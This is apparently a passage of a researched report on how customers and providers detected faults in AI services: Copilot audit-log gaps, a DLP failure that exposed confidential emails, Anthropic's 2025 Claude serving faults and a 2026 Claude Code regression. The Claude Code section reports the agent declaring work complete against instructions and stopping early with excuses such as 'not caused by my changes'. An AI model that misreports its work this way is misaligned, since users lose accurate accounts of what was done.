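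The number of customers with incomplete logs is unknown. Korman argues that the fault was so easy to trigger by accident that any organisation using Copilot before 18 August probably has gaps. Pistachio sells security training and monitoring, so it gains from the attention. Still, only Microsoft had the data to show whether he was exaggerating, and he says it never disputed his view of the fault's scope.

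### Unlogged changes to custom agents

While Korman's case was ending, researchers at Datadog, which sells monitoring software, found a different gap. Organisations use Copilot Studio to build their own agents, such as one that answers staff questions about holiday entitlement. Microsoft lists the administrative actions on these agents that the log should record. The Datadog team created an agent, carried out several of the listed actions, waited 24 hours for slow entries to arrive and then checked the log. Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, reports that some of the actions had produced no entry.

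The missing entries covered changes to how an agent checks its users' identity, whether it records conversations and whom its owner shares it with, as well as the release of new versions. These are among the changes an investigator would most want to see. Someone with editing rights could have given unauthorized people access to an agent and stopped it from recording conversations, and the log would have shown neither change. Knowles describes this as a possibility and reports no case of it happening.

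Datadog reported the gap on 2 September 2025. Microsoft reproduced it within two weeks and rated it "Important", as it had Korman's finding. It restored the entries by early October. For another event Datadog had reported, Microsoft decided the log was working as intended and changed its documentation to match.

The repair did not hold, and when Datadog tested again in November, two of the four kinds of entry were missing or appeared only sometimes. Microsoft said in December that another fix was coming, but the entries were still unreliable in January. On 2 March 2026 Microsoft told Datadog that its engineers could not reproduce the problem. Knowles published the findings eight days later, with the two gaps still unfixed. An intermittent fault like this may be worse for an investigator than a constant one, because finding some entries for a type of event encourages the investigator to believe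 that the log has them all.

Knowles suggests sign-in records as a partial substitute. They still show who used Copilot Studio on a given day, so a customer can list people to question even if it cannot see what they changed. Microsoft also warns that Copilot Studio does not log some of the channels through which people reach agents.

Datadog found the gap by performing known actions and then looking for them in the log, and Korman did much the same by accident. Any customer can do this check, which takes about an hour of work and a day's wait. It is the only method here that would reveal missing entries to a customer before an investigation depended on them.

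### Confidential emails in Copilot's answers

In the early 2026 fault, a protection failed while the audit log, as far as anyone has reported, was working normally. Two of Microsoft's controls are relevant to this fault.

A *sensitivity label* is a tag, such as "Confidential", that a person or an automatic rule attaches to an email or file. Some labels also add a visible marking or encrypt the content, while a simple label only classifies the item. A *data loss prevention policy* (DLP policy) can restrict what happens to items with a given label. For example, an administrator can write a rule that Copilot must not process anything labelled Confidential. Copilot should then leave such items out of its answers, even if the person asking wrote them.

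Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) shows how the controls should work together. Its author sent a message labelled Confidential about an invented Project Bunny, then asked Copilot Chat, the assistant's chat window, about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content.

From at least 21 January 2026, this protection did not cover emails in Outlook's Sent Items and Drafts folders, so Copilot Chat could summarise confidential messages there despite the policy. Sent mail tends to contain the decisions and figures that matter most, and, as TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out, sent messages presumably include the earlier emails in the thread. Inboxes seem to have been unaffected.

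Customers noticed the problem before Microsoft did, and first reported it on 21 January, according to Office 365 for IT Pros. Microsoft published service alert CW1226324 on 3 February. The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* describes Microsoft's log of updates, which shows that engineers found a code error and began deploying a fix within three hours of opening the case. The longer delay was the 13 days between the first complaint and the alert.

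According to The Stack, however, it is unclear whether 21 January was the date of the first complaints or of a software update that broke the policy. This affects how far back a customer should search. If it was the date of the first complaints, the fault could have begun earlier, and Copilot Chat had been reaching business customers since September 2025.

The alert attracted little attention at first. Its opening message described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages", which could mean a poor summary as easily as a failed security control. Office 365 for IT Pros wrote about the alert on 13 February, after a reader's comment brought it to the attention of the author, who then found that it covered his own organisation. Wider coverage began with a report on the technology site BleepingComputer, which CPO Magazine dates to 18 February, 15 days after the alert and four weeks after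 the first complaints.

On that day Microsoft said it was contacting some of the affected customers. On 19 February it was still monitoring the deployment of the fix and expected to finish by the 24th. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026) records the fault in a public monitor of AI incidents.

### Microsoft's statement, and what it left out

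Microsoft told ITPro (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*) and other outlets that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". Copilot had returned the affected messages to the users who wrote them. Microsoft said that its access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact", although Copilot had not behaved as intended. It added that it had updated the configuration for business customers worldwide.

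The claim about access is plausible, and no published report contradicts it. If true, it rules out the worst possibility, that one employee's question brought up another's confidential mail. But customers write DLP policies for Copilot to keep certain text out of an AI system's processing and answers, even when the user is allowed to read that text. They may do so because a client's contract forbids such processing, or because a summary is easy to paste into a document that carries no label. The policy did not work for these two folders, so it was "intact" only in the sense that nobody had deleted or altered it.

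Microsoft's statement does not say how many organisations were affected, when the fault began or how the error entered the code. The Stack asked whether Copilot had sent any data outside customers' organisations and whether sensitive information had crossed internal boundaries, but Microsoft did not answer. The later statement partly answers the second question. Office 365 for IT Pros asked for a post-incident report explaining whether the error had always been there or was introduced by a change. The blog also asked how testing had missed it, since confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items.

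This kind of failure is hard to see in a log. The audit record can name a policy that blocks Copilot from an email, but if the policy fails to act, the record names no policy and looks like the record of an email that no policy covered. An alert that counts blocked items would show a slight fall at most. A person could notice the fault if they knew an email was confidential and saw its contents in an answer, which is probably how customers came to report it.

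Microsoft later announced, in a mid-2026 notice to administrators titled *Data Loss Prevention*, that users would see a standard message whenever a policy had kept content out of an answer. This may make such failures easier to spot, because staff who are used to the message might notice when it does not appear.

### What an affected customer could reconstruct

If the law firm had the DLP policy in place and learned of the fault from the press on 18 February, its administrators could first check Microsoft's service alerts. Office 365 for IT Pros learned from these alerts that its own organisation was affected. The administrators would then want to know which confidential emails Copilot had used, who had asked the questions, and what the answers contained. Microsoft published no method for finding this out, but its documentation suggests one.

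Administrators can start with the audit log, searching for all Copilot interactions between a date somewhat before 21 January and the end of the repair. Purview's search page cannot filter on the items that Copilot opened, so administrators would have to export the results and filter them in a spreadsheet. The useful rows list an email with the Confidential label's identifier and show no sign that a policy blocked it. Each row also gives the user and the time.

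These rows are only candidates, for several reasons:

- A listed email is not proof that Copilot summarised it. In July 2025 Microsoft explained that an item under a DLP policy could still appear among an answer's citations although Copilot did not use its content.
- The documented fields identify the email but do not include its folder. Someone would have to find the message in the mailbox, and a draft may since have been sent or deleted.
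- The error concerned the handling of labelled mail, and Microsoft has not said whether the audit records for these emails carried the label correctly. If they did not, a search by label would miss them, and the firm would have to check every email that Copilot had opened in those weeks.

Compliance staff could resolve the first doubt by searching the listed users' mailboxes for the conversation text and reading Copilot's answers from the relevant days. For example, the solicitor might have asked Copilot on 28 January what the firm had told a client about a settlement, and the audit record might list three emails, one of them a confidential draft. If the answer includes a figure that appears only in the draft, Copilot used the draft. If the answer mentions only that such a message exists, the policy may have worked as it did for Project Bunny.

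The firm would find it harder to establish where the answer went afterwards. Microsoft's training page lists a type of audit record for exporting or copying Copilot's text out of the program, so the firm could look for such a record shortly after the answer. No record would show that the solicitor had read the figure aloud in a meeting or retyped it into a letter.

The firm could not learn from its own records why the policy failed or when the failure began, unless the first suspicious row fell well before 21 January. Even then, that row would be evidence about only one organisation. Only Microsoft could compare many customers and examine the history of its code.

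The firm had limited time for this work because, under the default settings, audit records from 21 January 2026 expired around 20 July, and those from 19 February around 18 August. The text of the conversations could have been deleted much sooner, depending on the firm's retention policy. An early legal hold on the affected mailboxes would have preserved the conversations, and exporting the audit records would have preserved the list of emails.

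Such a search intrudes on staff. To find out whether Copilot mishandled a few confidential emails, somebody has to read colleagues' private questions to the assistant, most of which have nothing to do with the fault. Keeping the log separate from the text of the conversations helps limit the intrusion, because the firm can use the log to choose a few mailboxes to search.

Keeping the records also creates legal risk. Office 365 for IT Pros reports a warning from the law firm Redgrave that a list of the files Copilot consulted could lead an opponent in a lawsuit to demand those files, even if Copilot had only opened them briefly while looking for an answer. A customer might reasonably respond by shortening its retention periods. A law firm that had set the retention period for Copilot's responses to zero days for that reason could have named the emails Copilot opened in January, but it could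 not have told its clients what Copilot had written about them.

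## Claude in August and September 2025: user complaints and limits on reading conversations

Microsoft's customers could tell that Copilot had ignored their policy because they recognised a confidential email in its answer. Users have much less evidence when a model's answers get slightly worse, as happened in August and September 2025 with Claude, the family of models made by the American company Anthropic. Users complained for weeks before Anthropic found the causes, although it ran the models, stored many of the conversations and received the ratings. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

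Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September 2025. It is more detailed than Anthropic's usual accounts of its infrastructure, but nobody outside the company has the data to check its figures. Anthropic described no injury, loss or breach of law. Under the OECD's definitions, the faults were therefore quality problems, or hazards where someone might have relied on a damaged answer.

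### Three faults

The first fault sent requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic was preparing servers for a version of Sonnet 4, its mid-sized model, with a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens. From 5 August, its routing software sent some ordinary, shorter requests to these servers, which gave worse answers to them. Anthropic did not explain why those servers handled short requests badly.

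The fault at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers, which unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. The share of affected requests peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Anthropic began deploying a fix on 4 September.

The second fault corrupted the text of replies. On 25 August Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. As a result, a feature meant to speed up the model occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belonged in the answer. A reply to an English question might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. The corruption affected the larger Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

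The third fault was in the step that chooses the next word. Claude calculates a probability for each possible next token, discards the very unlikely ones, and picks one of the rest at random, weighted by probability. Suppose it has written "Payment is due within 30" and gives "days" a probability of 96% and "working" 2%. Normally it writes "days". If the software drops the most probable token before the choice, Claude may write "working days", which changes the deadline but still reads normally.

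Anthropic had seen a version of this problem in December 2024, when its code sometimes dropped the most probable token, and had added a workaround. In late August 2025, engineers rewrote the code to fix what they believed was the root cause, a mismatch in numerical precision between parts of the calculation, and removed the workaround. The workaround had been hiding a second error in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chips. The compiler mishandled a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, so the shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results.

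This error was hard to catch because it depended on unrelated things, such as which calculations ran just before and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could fail once and work the next time. Anthropic confirmed the error on Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It reversed the change on Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user reports that fitted the error. Engineers never reproduced the error on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too as a precaution.

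| Fault | Models and dates on Anthropic's own platform | Share of requests | Amazon's and Google's platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Sonnet 4, from 5 August; fix began 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | Amazon: at most 0.18%; Google: under 0.0004% |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August–2 September | Not published | Unaffected |
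| Compiler error | Haiku 3.5, late August–4 September; Opus 3, late August–12 September; possibly Sonnet 4 | Not published | Unaffected |

A customer's audit log would probably have looked normal throughout, showing requests to the chosen model under its usual name and the answers returned. Customers cannot see which server handled a request or which compiler prepared the code, so only Anthropic could have linked a bad answer to any of these causes.

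### Which users received the bad answers

Anthropic's *Data policies*, a page from around the time of the faults, divides users into consumers and commercial users. Consumers are people on the Free, Pro and Max plans, even when they use Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. Commercial users are those on the Team and Enterprise plans, those who build products on Anthropic's API (the interface through which other software calls the model), government users, and those who reach Claude through another company's platform, the main ones being Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

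Enterprise customers that bought Claude through Amazon or Google were largely unaffected. Only the first fault occurred on those platforms. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and affected fewer than four requests in a million on Google's Vertex AI.

Enterprise customers that bought directly from Anthropic were exposed along with consumers. Anthropic's status notice, *Model output quality* (2025), lists claude.ai, the developer console, the API and Claude Code as affected. Claude.ai and Claude Code have both consumer and business users, while the console and the API mainly serve developers. Anthropic did not publish separate figures for consumers and businesses, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the bad answers went to people at work.

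About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Misrouting a small share of requests could affect this many users, because programmers send many messages. If each message had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, independently of the others, someone who sent 45 would have about a 30% chance of at least one misrouted message (1 − 0.992⁴⁵).

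The chances were not independent, however, because Anthropic's routing is "sticky". Once the wrong server had answered a request, it was likely to answer the follow-ups too. Some people therefore got a long run of poor answers while colleagues using the same product got none. A manager who received one complaint and checked with the rest of the team could reasonably have concluded that the complainer was doing something wrong.

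### Why the complaints took weeks to lead to a cause

Users began reporting worse answers in early August. By the end of the month, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, developers were widely sharing examples on Reddit, X and YouTube, and some suspected Anthropic of throttling quality or quietly swapping the models.

The software developer Simon Willison noted in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that complaints about declining model quality often turn out to be unfounded. Users who get several bad answers in a row readily suspect a change, even when they have just been unlucky. Anthropic wrote that it could not at first distinguish the August reports from the normal variation in user feedback.

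Anthropic posted its first notice about the problem on 29 August, according to a copy on the monitoring site IsDown, *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025). In it, Anthropic told users that Opus 4.1 had given some of them worse answers from 25 to 28 August because of a change to the software that runs the models, and that it had reversed the change for Opus 4.1. The dates match the corrupted-output fault, which continued on Sonnet 4 for another five days. Also on 29 August, the routing change made the first fault much worse. Negative reports jumped that day, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them to the routing change, which looked like a standard adjustment.

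In a notice on 9 September, Anthropic described two resolved faults and thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate them. It also said the routing fault was fixed, but later wrote that it finished rolling out that fix on its own platform by 16 September and on Bedrock by 18 September. Anthropic added Opus 3 to the notice on 12 September. The postmortem appeared 43 days after the first fault began.

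A complaint from the same day shows how little an outsider could contribute to the diagnosis. In the blog post *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), a user wrote that Opus 4.1 had lost track of a 7,000-word document after about 2,000 words. The user suspected that the cause was new usage limits, which Anthropic had introduced on 28 August, and demanded change logs, routing percentages and exact rollout times. The post doesn't date the conversation, so readers cannot tell whether it took place during the three days when Opus 4.1 was faulty. Anthropic later published several of the figures the user wanted. It also denied ever reducing quality because of demand, time of day or server load, but outsiders cannot verify this.

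Anthropic had several safeguards that could have caught the faults sooner. Before releasing a change to everyone, Anthropic runs benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and safety tests, has its engineers try out samples, and gives the change to a small "canary" group of users. The tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, a coding assistant that makes a syntax error may see the program fail and correct it. A test that checks only the finished program would count this as a success, even though a user would notice the wasted time.

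The reports were also hard to interpret because the symptoms varied. Users described Thai characters in responses, code that did not run and forgetfulness, on different models and at different rates. Anthropic wrote that these reports looked like random, inconsistent degradation and did not point to a single cause, and there was in fact more than one.

The company also lacked a clear way to connect a rise in complaints to its own recent changes. Even the audit ledger that Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian propose might not have helped much, because its deployment entries do not cover changes in how servers share their load. To record such a change, someone would have had to decide beforehand that it could affect answers.

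### A fault hidden in a million ratings

An invented example shows why the ratings alone might not have raised an alarm. Suppose a provider gives a million answers a day and users rate 0.5% of them as bad, so on a normal day it receives 5,000 bad ratings. A fault then raises the bad-rating rate to 5% among the answers it affects. That is a tenfold rise, so each affected answer adds on average 0.045 bad ratings to the count. If the fault affects 0.8% of answers, as the first fault did at the start, the day's total rises by

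1,000,000 × 0.008 × (0.05 − 0.005) = 360

If bad ratings varied only by chance, with each answer equally likely to get one, the daily count would typically differ from its average by about 70 (the square root of 1,000,000 × 0.005 × 0.995). The increase of 360 would be about five times that, and a statistician would have no doubt that something had changed.

Real counts also change for many other reasons, such as different usage at weekends, a popular post that prompts a wave of thumbs-downs, or a new feature that brings in users who are harder to please. If the count normally varies by 10%, or 500 ratings, in either direction, an extra 360 would be too small to distinguish from that variation. With 16% affected for a whole day, the fault would add 7,200 bad ratings and more than double the total, which would be hard to miss. This fits what happened at Anthropic, where complaints were ambiguous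 for weeks and then spiked after the routing change.

Suppose one customer receives 2,000 of these answers a day and counts its own staff's ratings. It would normally see 10 bad ratings a day.

| Who counts | Share of answers affected | Normal bad ratings a day | Added by the fault | Typical chance variation | Ordinary swing of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, 1,000,000 answers | 0.8% | 5,000 | 360 | 70 | 500 |
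| Provider, 1,000,000 answers | 16% | 5,000 | 7,200 | 70 | 500 |
| Customer, 2,000 answers | 0.8% | 10 | 0.7 | 3 | 1 |
| Customer, 2,000 answers | 16% | 10 | 14 | 3 | 1 |

At 0.8%, the customer would see less than one extra bad rating a day. Even if chance were the only source of day-to-day variation, the customer would need to average about 170 days of ratings to see the difference clearly (three standard errors), and the first fault stayed at its low level for only 24 days. At 16%, the daily count would rise from 10 to about 24, which anyone who looked would notice, but few customers are likely to check such a small number every day.

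With sticky routing, the 16 affected answers at 0.8% might all go to one employee and leave everyone else unaffected. The count would barely change, but that employee would have good evidence of a problem if anyone asked.

The provider would have the best chance of noticing the fault if it divided its ratings by server. In the example, the 8,000 misrouted answers would attract 400 bad ratings instead of the usual 40, and the difference would be plain on the first day. Nobody would have to read a conversation to make this comparison. However, the provider would need a record of which server produced each rated answer, and Anthropic has not said whether its ratings included this. Engineers would also get false alarms if they divided the ratings in hundreds of ways and investigated every unusual result.

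The rates in the example are guesses, and the true ones could make detection easier or harder. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a later guide to testing AI products, describes user feedback as sparse, self-selected, skewed towards severe problems and rarely accompanied by an explanation. An answer corrupted with Thai characters would probably attract far more complaints than one that was merely less intelligent. The rate of bad ratings would then differ between faults, and the least noticeable fault could last longest.

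### Feedback as permission to read a conversation

Once engineers suspected a fault, they needed example conversations to find or reproduce it. Anthropic wrote that its internal privacy controls kept engineers from getting these examples by limiting how and when they can see users' conversations, particularly those that nobody has reported as feedback. Anthropic tells consumer users that its employees cannot open their conversations by default, except when the user has agreed to share a conversation as part of giving feedback or when designated safety staff need to check it for a breach of the usage rules.

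A thumbs-down can therefore let the company read the conversation, as well as register dissatisfaction. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when someone on a commercial account clicks either thumb, the company stores the whole conversation, including the model settings, for up to five years. The company separates the conversation from the user's and customer's identifiers before using it.

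In the invented example, users would have rated 5,360 answers as bad on a day when the fault affected 0.8% of answers. Engineers could read those conversations, and 400 of them would involve the fault. A random sample of 100 would contain about seven faulty answers. These would be easy to spot if the fault had put Thai characters into English answers. If it had sent requests to the wrong server, they would look like ordinary poor answers, among 93 others that users disliked for other reasons. Engineers could not read the remaining 7,600 faulty answers because nobody had complained about them.

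Removing the identifiers protects users but takes away another clue. Twenty bad ratings from one company in one afternoon would suggest a fault that kept affecting the same few users, but without identifiers they look like unrelated complaints. An investigator also cannot ask users what they were trying to do, and the conversation may not make it clear.

Owners of Team and Enterprise plans can switch off their members' ratings, according to Anthropic's *Manage user feedback settings on Team and Enterprise plans*. In Claude Code, the /bug command sent Anthropic a full copy of the conversation, including code, but the company turned it off by default for people who used Claude Code through Bedrock or Vertex. If the first fault had affected those platforms as much as Anthropic's own, Anthropic would have had fewer reports of it to examine.

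Customers have good reasons for switching feedback off. An employee who clicks thumbs-down on a summary may send Anthropic a client's contract that she had pasted into the chat. The client has no say in this, and the employer may not know about it. Anthropic normally does not train its models on commercial customers' conversations, but it may train on those that users submit as feedback.

Anthropic also began keeping Claude Code feedback transcripts for longer at about the time of these events. In an earlier version of its *Data usage* page, the company promised to keep them for only 30 days, because of their sensitivity, and not to train models on them. By October 2025 it was keeping transcripts sent with /bug for five years. The longer period helps engineers compare old faults with new ones, but it gives cautious employers another reason to forbid the command.

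Anthropic keeps unreported conversations for much less time. It normally deletes API customers' inputs and outputs within 30 days, according to *How long do you store my organization's data?*. An API conversation from 5 August, the first day of the routing fault, would have been deleted by 4 September, the day Anthropic began deploying the fix. Looser access rules would not have let engineers read it after that.

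### The tools Anthropic promised

At the end of the postmortem, Anthropic said it had developed tests that could better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and would keep improving them. It also said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users, to catch errors such as the routing fault, and promised tools for investigating user reports without sacrificing privacy. It had already added a check for unexpected characters before new software goes live.

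Continuous tests on live servers avoid the privacy problem because the company writes the questions itself. They also don't rely on user complaints, because the company knows what a good answer looks like. But they can miss faults that affect few requests. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests will affect about eight in a thousand test questions, and Claude may answer some of those correctly anyway. To notice the fault quickly, the company would have to run the tests very often or test each group of servers separately.

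Anthropic does not appear to have published the results of the continuous tests or the privacy-preserving tools. In April 2026, it described a new set of faults in Claude Code in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It wrote that early reports had again been hard to tell from normal variation and that its tests had not at first reproduced the problems. This suggests that complaints were still difficult to interpret seven months later, but the faults were in the Claude Code product rather than the servers, so they do not prove that the promised server tests were missing or had failed. Anthropic again credited users who had submitted feedback or posted examples that others could reproduce.

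One change did give users a more careful way to share a conversation. Anthropic's *Changelog* for Claude Code records a new survey that asks users how a session is going, and a business customer's administrators can set how often it appears. According to the 2026 version of Anthropic's *Data usage* page, answering the survey records only the rating. A separate question may then ask whether Anthropic can look at the transcript, and the software uploads nothing unless the user chooses "Yes". Anthropic keeps these transcripts for up to six months and does not train models on them.

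Separating the two questions should produce more ratings, since people can report a bad session without sharing their code. The software asks a sample of users, so Anthropic also hears from some who would not have complained unprompted. This makes the ratings more useful for spotting a fault than thumbs-downs alone. However, users can dismiss the survey, and the cause of a bad session is still hard for engineers to find from a rating without a transcript. Anthropic has not said whether it created the survey in response to the 2025 faults.

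Customers can also use the survey themselves. An organisation that blocks other feedback to Anthropic can send the ratings to its own monitoring system, where staff can compare them by week and by team. If a fault kept affecting the same few users, staff would see a cluster of poorly rated sessions and know whose they were. Anthropic would receive neither the ratings nor the transcripts, so it would learn of the cluster only if the customer reported it.

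## Claude Code in early 2026: a customer's analysis of its own session logs

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, saves session logs on the user's computer. Anthropic held nearly all the evidence about the 2025 faults, but in April 2026 a customer published measurements from its own session logs more than two weeks before Anthropic explained what had gone wrong.

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, filed a public bug report about Claude Code on GitHub, issue 42796, titled *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*. She used the account name stellaraccident, which PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* connected to her through a LinkedIn post. According to AI Suka (2026), an anonymous blog, she reported that Claude ignored instructions, proposed "simplest fixes" that were wrong, did the opposite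 of what she asked, and declared work complete against instructions.

Ben Vanik, the engineer who supplied the data, posted the full text, including the measurements, in a follow-up comment under the name benvanik. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026) covers 6,852 session files, 17,871 thinking blocks and 234,760 tool calls from 30 January to 1 April 2026. A thinking block is a passage of reasoning that Claude writes for itself before it answers or acts.

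News reports generally credited Laurenzo with the analysis, but Vanik wrote that Claude had produced it from his data. Most of the files came from parts of IREE, a compiler project that Laurenzo also works on. Vanik paid for a Max subscription, which is a consumer plan, so an employer would probably have had no copy of these sessions to search.

### Reads, edits and interruptions

The main measure is how many times Claude read files per edit. Before changing a function, a careful programmer reads the file, looks up the other places that use the function and checks its tests. A fall in reads per edit suggests that Claude had begun changing code it had not studied. In one kind of error in Vanik's logs, Claude inserted new code between a function and the comment explaining it, without having read the file to see where the comment ended.

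| Measure | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 Mar | 8–23 Mar | 24 Mar–1 Apr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | Not given |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | Not given |
| Whole-file rewrites, as a share of all changes | 4.9% | Not given | 10.0% | 11.1% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |
| Visible reversals ("oh wait", "actually") per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 | 26.6 |

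Reads per edit fell by 70% between the first period and the third. This is a rate, so heavier use alone would not have changed it.

An interruption is a press of the Escape key while Claude is working. It is implicit feedback, and it has an advantage over a thumbs-down as evidence of a fault. Few users give ratings, but anyone watching may press Escape to stop a bad change, even if they don't care about reporting it. The log also records what Claude was doing at the time.

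Frustrated wording is weaker evidence. The share of Vanik's prompts with signs of frustration rose from 5.8% before 8 March to 9.8% after it, and he used "great" and "please" about half as often. The analysis emphasizes a 642% rise in his use of "simplest", but the rates and word totals imply a rise from about 4 uses to about 18. The list of negative words includes "wrong" and "broken", which programmers also use when calmly describing a bug.

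### The script that caught Claude stopping early

Claude Code lets users attach their own scripts, called hooks, that run at set moments. Vanik's script ran whenever Claude was about to stop and hand control back to him. It searched Claude's last message for more than 30 phrases, such as "should I continue?", "good stopping point" and "not caused by my changes". If it found one, it blocked the stop and told Claude to carry on. According to the analysis, the script fired 173 times in the 17 days from 8 March and never before that date.

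This is the most quoted figure in the analysis and one of the least reliable. Vanik added each phrase after a specific incident, so a script built to catch the excuses Claude made in March would probably find few in February. The analysis does not give the date he installed the script. It reports zero matches in the "entire history", which could mean that he searched the older files with the finished list of phrases, but it describes no such search.

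The numbers are also inconsistent, since the five categories of phrases total 149 and the daily counts total 176. The script flagged phrases such as "existing bug" and "known issue" even when they were true, because Vanik's rules required Claude to treat every failure as its own. Finally, 173 is a count, not a rate, and Vanik ran far more sessions in March than in February. A fairer test would run the finished phrase list over all the files and divide the matches by the number of replies.

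### Estimating reasoning that the files no longer held

In early March, Anthropic stopped sending the text of Claude's reasoning to users' computers by default. In Vanik's files, the text was missing from 1.5% of thinking blocks on 5 March, from 58.4% on 8 March and from all of them by 12 March. Each block still carried a signature, a long encrypted string. In the 7,146 blocks that had both text and signature, the lengths of the two were strongly correlated (0.971), so the analysis used signature length to estimate how much Claude had reasoned.

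The typical reasoning block shrank from about 2,200 characters between 30 January and 8 February to about 720 in late February and 560 in the first days of March. After Anthropic had hidden all the text, the estimate was about 600. These figures contradict the opening summary's claim that the hiding of the text "correlates precisely" with the decline in quality. Claude's reasoning had already lost two thirds of its length before any text was hidden, and it did not shrink further afterwards. Reads per edit fell at around the same time, from 6.3 in the week of 2 February to 2.8 in the week of 16 February. The analysis later makes the more defensible claim that shorter reasoning caused the decline and that hiding the text kept users from noticing.

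The analysis also suggests that Anthropic rationed reasoning according to server load. Its evidence is that after 8 March, median signature length varied 8.8-fold between hours of the day, up from 2.6-fold before. But the highest median came from the hour beginning at 1 a.m., which had only 13 blocks. Among hours with at least 100 blocks, the medians ranged from 988 to 2,616 characters, or about 2.6-fold, the same as before 8 March.

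### Cherny's reply

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on Monday 6 April and copied his answer to Hacker News, a programmers' forum where he posts as bcherny. He wrote that the change in early March hid reasoning from the screen but didn't affect how much Claude reasoned. It reduced waiting times because Anthropic no longer had to produce summaries of the reasoning for display. Users could restore the summaries with a setting.

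Cherny also suggested that Claude, when it analysed the files, had mistaken missing text for missing reasoning. This is a fair warning about the method, but it does not undermine the estimates from signatures, which did not need the text. Vanik had also intercepted the traffic from Anthropic and found that no reasoning text arrived, but this would happen whether Anthropic had shortened the reasoning or only withheld it.

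Cherny did not dispute that reasoning had become shorter. He named two changes that could have contributed:

- On 9 February, with the launch of the model Opus 4.6, Claude Code switched to *adaptive thinking*, in which the model decides how long to reason on each turn instead of working to a fixed budget.
- On 3 March, Anthropic lowered the default *effort*, a setting that trades longer reasoning against speed and cost, from high to medium.

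He described both as February changes, but the second came too late to explain a fall in late February. Anthropic had announced the lower effort in a dialog box, and users could reverse it. One user replied that he had not known about the change until output quality "nosedived", and that he had lost perhaps a day of work because of it.

Anthropic closed the report. When a reader questioned this, Cherny answered that it looked like a fairly clear case of the default effort setting. He had also asked users to submit bad sessions with the /bug command and post the identifiers, and one user posted five. A few hours after his answer, Cherny wrote that the transcripts showed a different problem. All of this user's requests had run at high effort, but Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number and part of a code identifier. The turns with deep reasoning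 were correct. Cherny suspected adaptive thinking, suggested turning it off and said his team was investigating. The user turned it off and reported similarly poor results.

### The three faults Anthropic confirmed

Anthropic published its explanation on 23 April. It confirmed three faults in Claude Code and two related products, and said that its API was unaffected.

The first was the lower default effort, which Anthropic dated to 4 March. In its tests, medium effort had been slightly less intelligent but much faster, and it avoided long pauses that made the program seem frozen. Users soon complained. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most users stayed on the default. The company restored high effort as the default on 7 April, the day after Cherny's reply.

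The second was a bug that repeatedly removed Claude's earlier reasoning from the conversation. Claude normally keeps this reasoning so that it can see why it made each change. Anthropic temporarily stores active conversations in a cache, which makes the next request cheaper, and clears them after a period without use. From 26 March, when a user returned after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to remove the old reasoning once, to save the cost of processing it again. Because of the bug, it did so on every turn for the rest of the session, leaving Claude with less and less record of why it had made its changes. The repeated removals also kept requests from using the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

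Anthropic took more than a week to find this bug, and fixed it on 10 April. The change that caused it had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and everyday use by staff. Two unrelated changes helped to hide the bug. One was an experiment that ran only inside Anthropic. The other, to how Claude Code displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version.

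The third was an instruction in Claude Code's system prompt, the text sent to the model with every request. From 16 April, it limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic removed the prompt's lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in quality. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

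Willison (2026), in *24th April 2026*, concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems", although the models themselves were not at fault. Anthropic disclosed the causes in detail, but Rajesh Jethwa, a software consultant quoted by LeadDev, noted that the explanation came about seven weeks after the first fault.

### Where the two accounts agree

| Claim in the customer's analysis | Anthropic's account | State of the evidence |
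|---|---|---|
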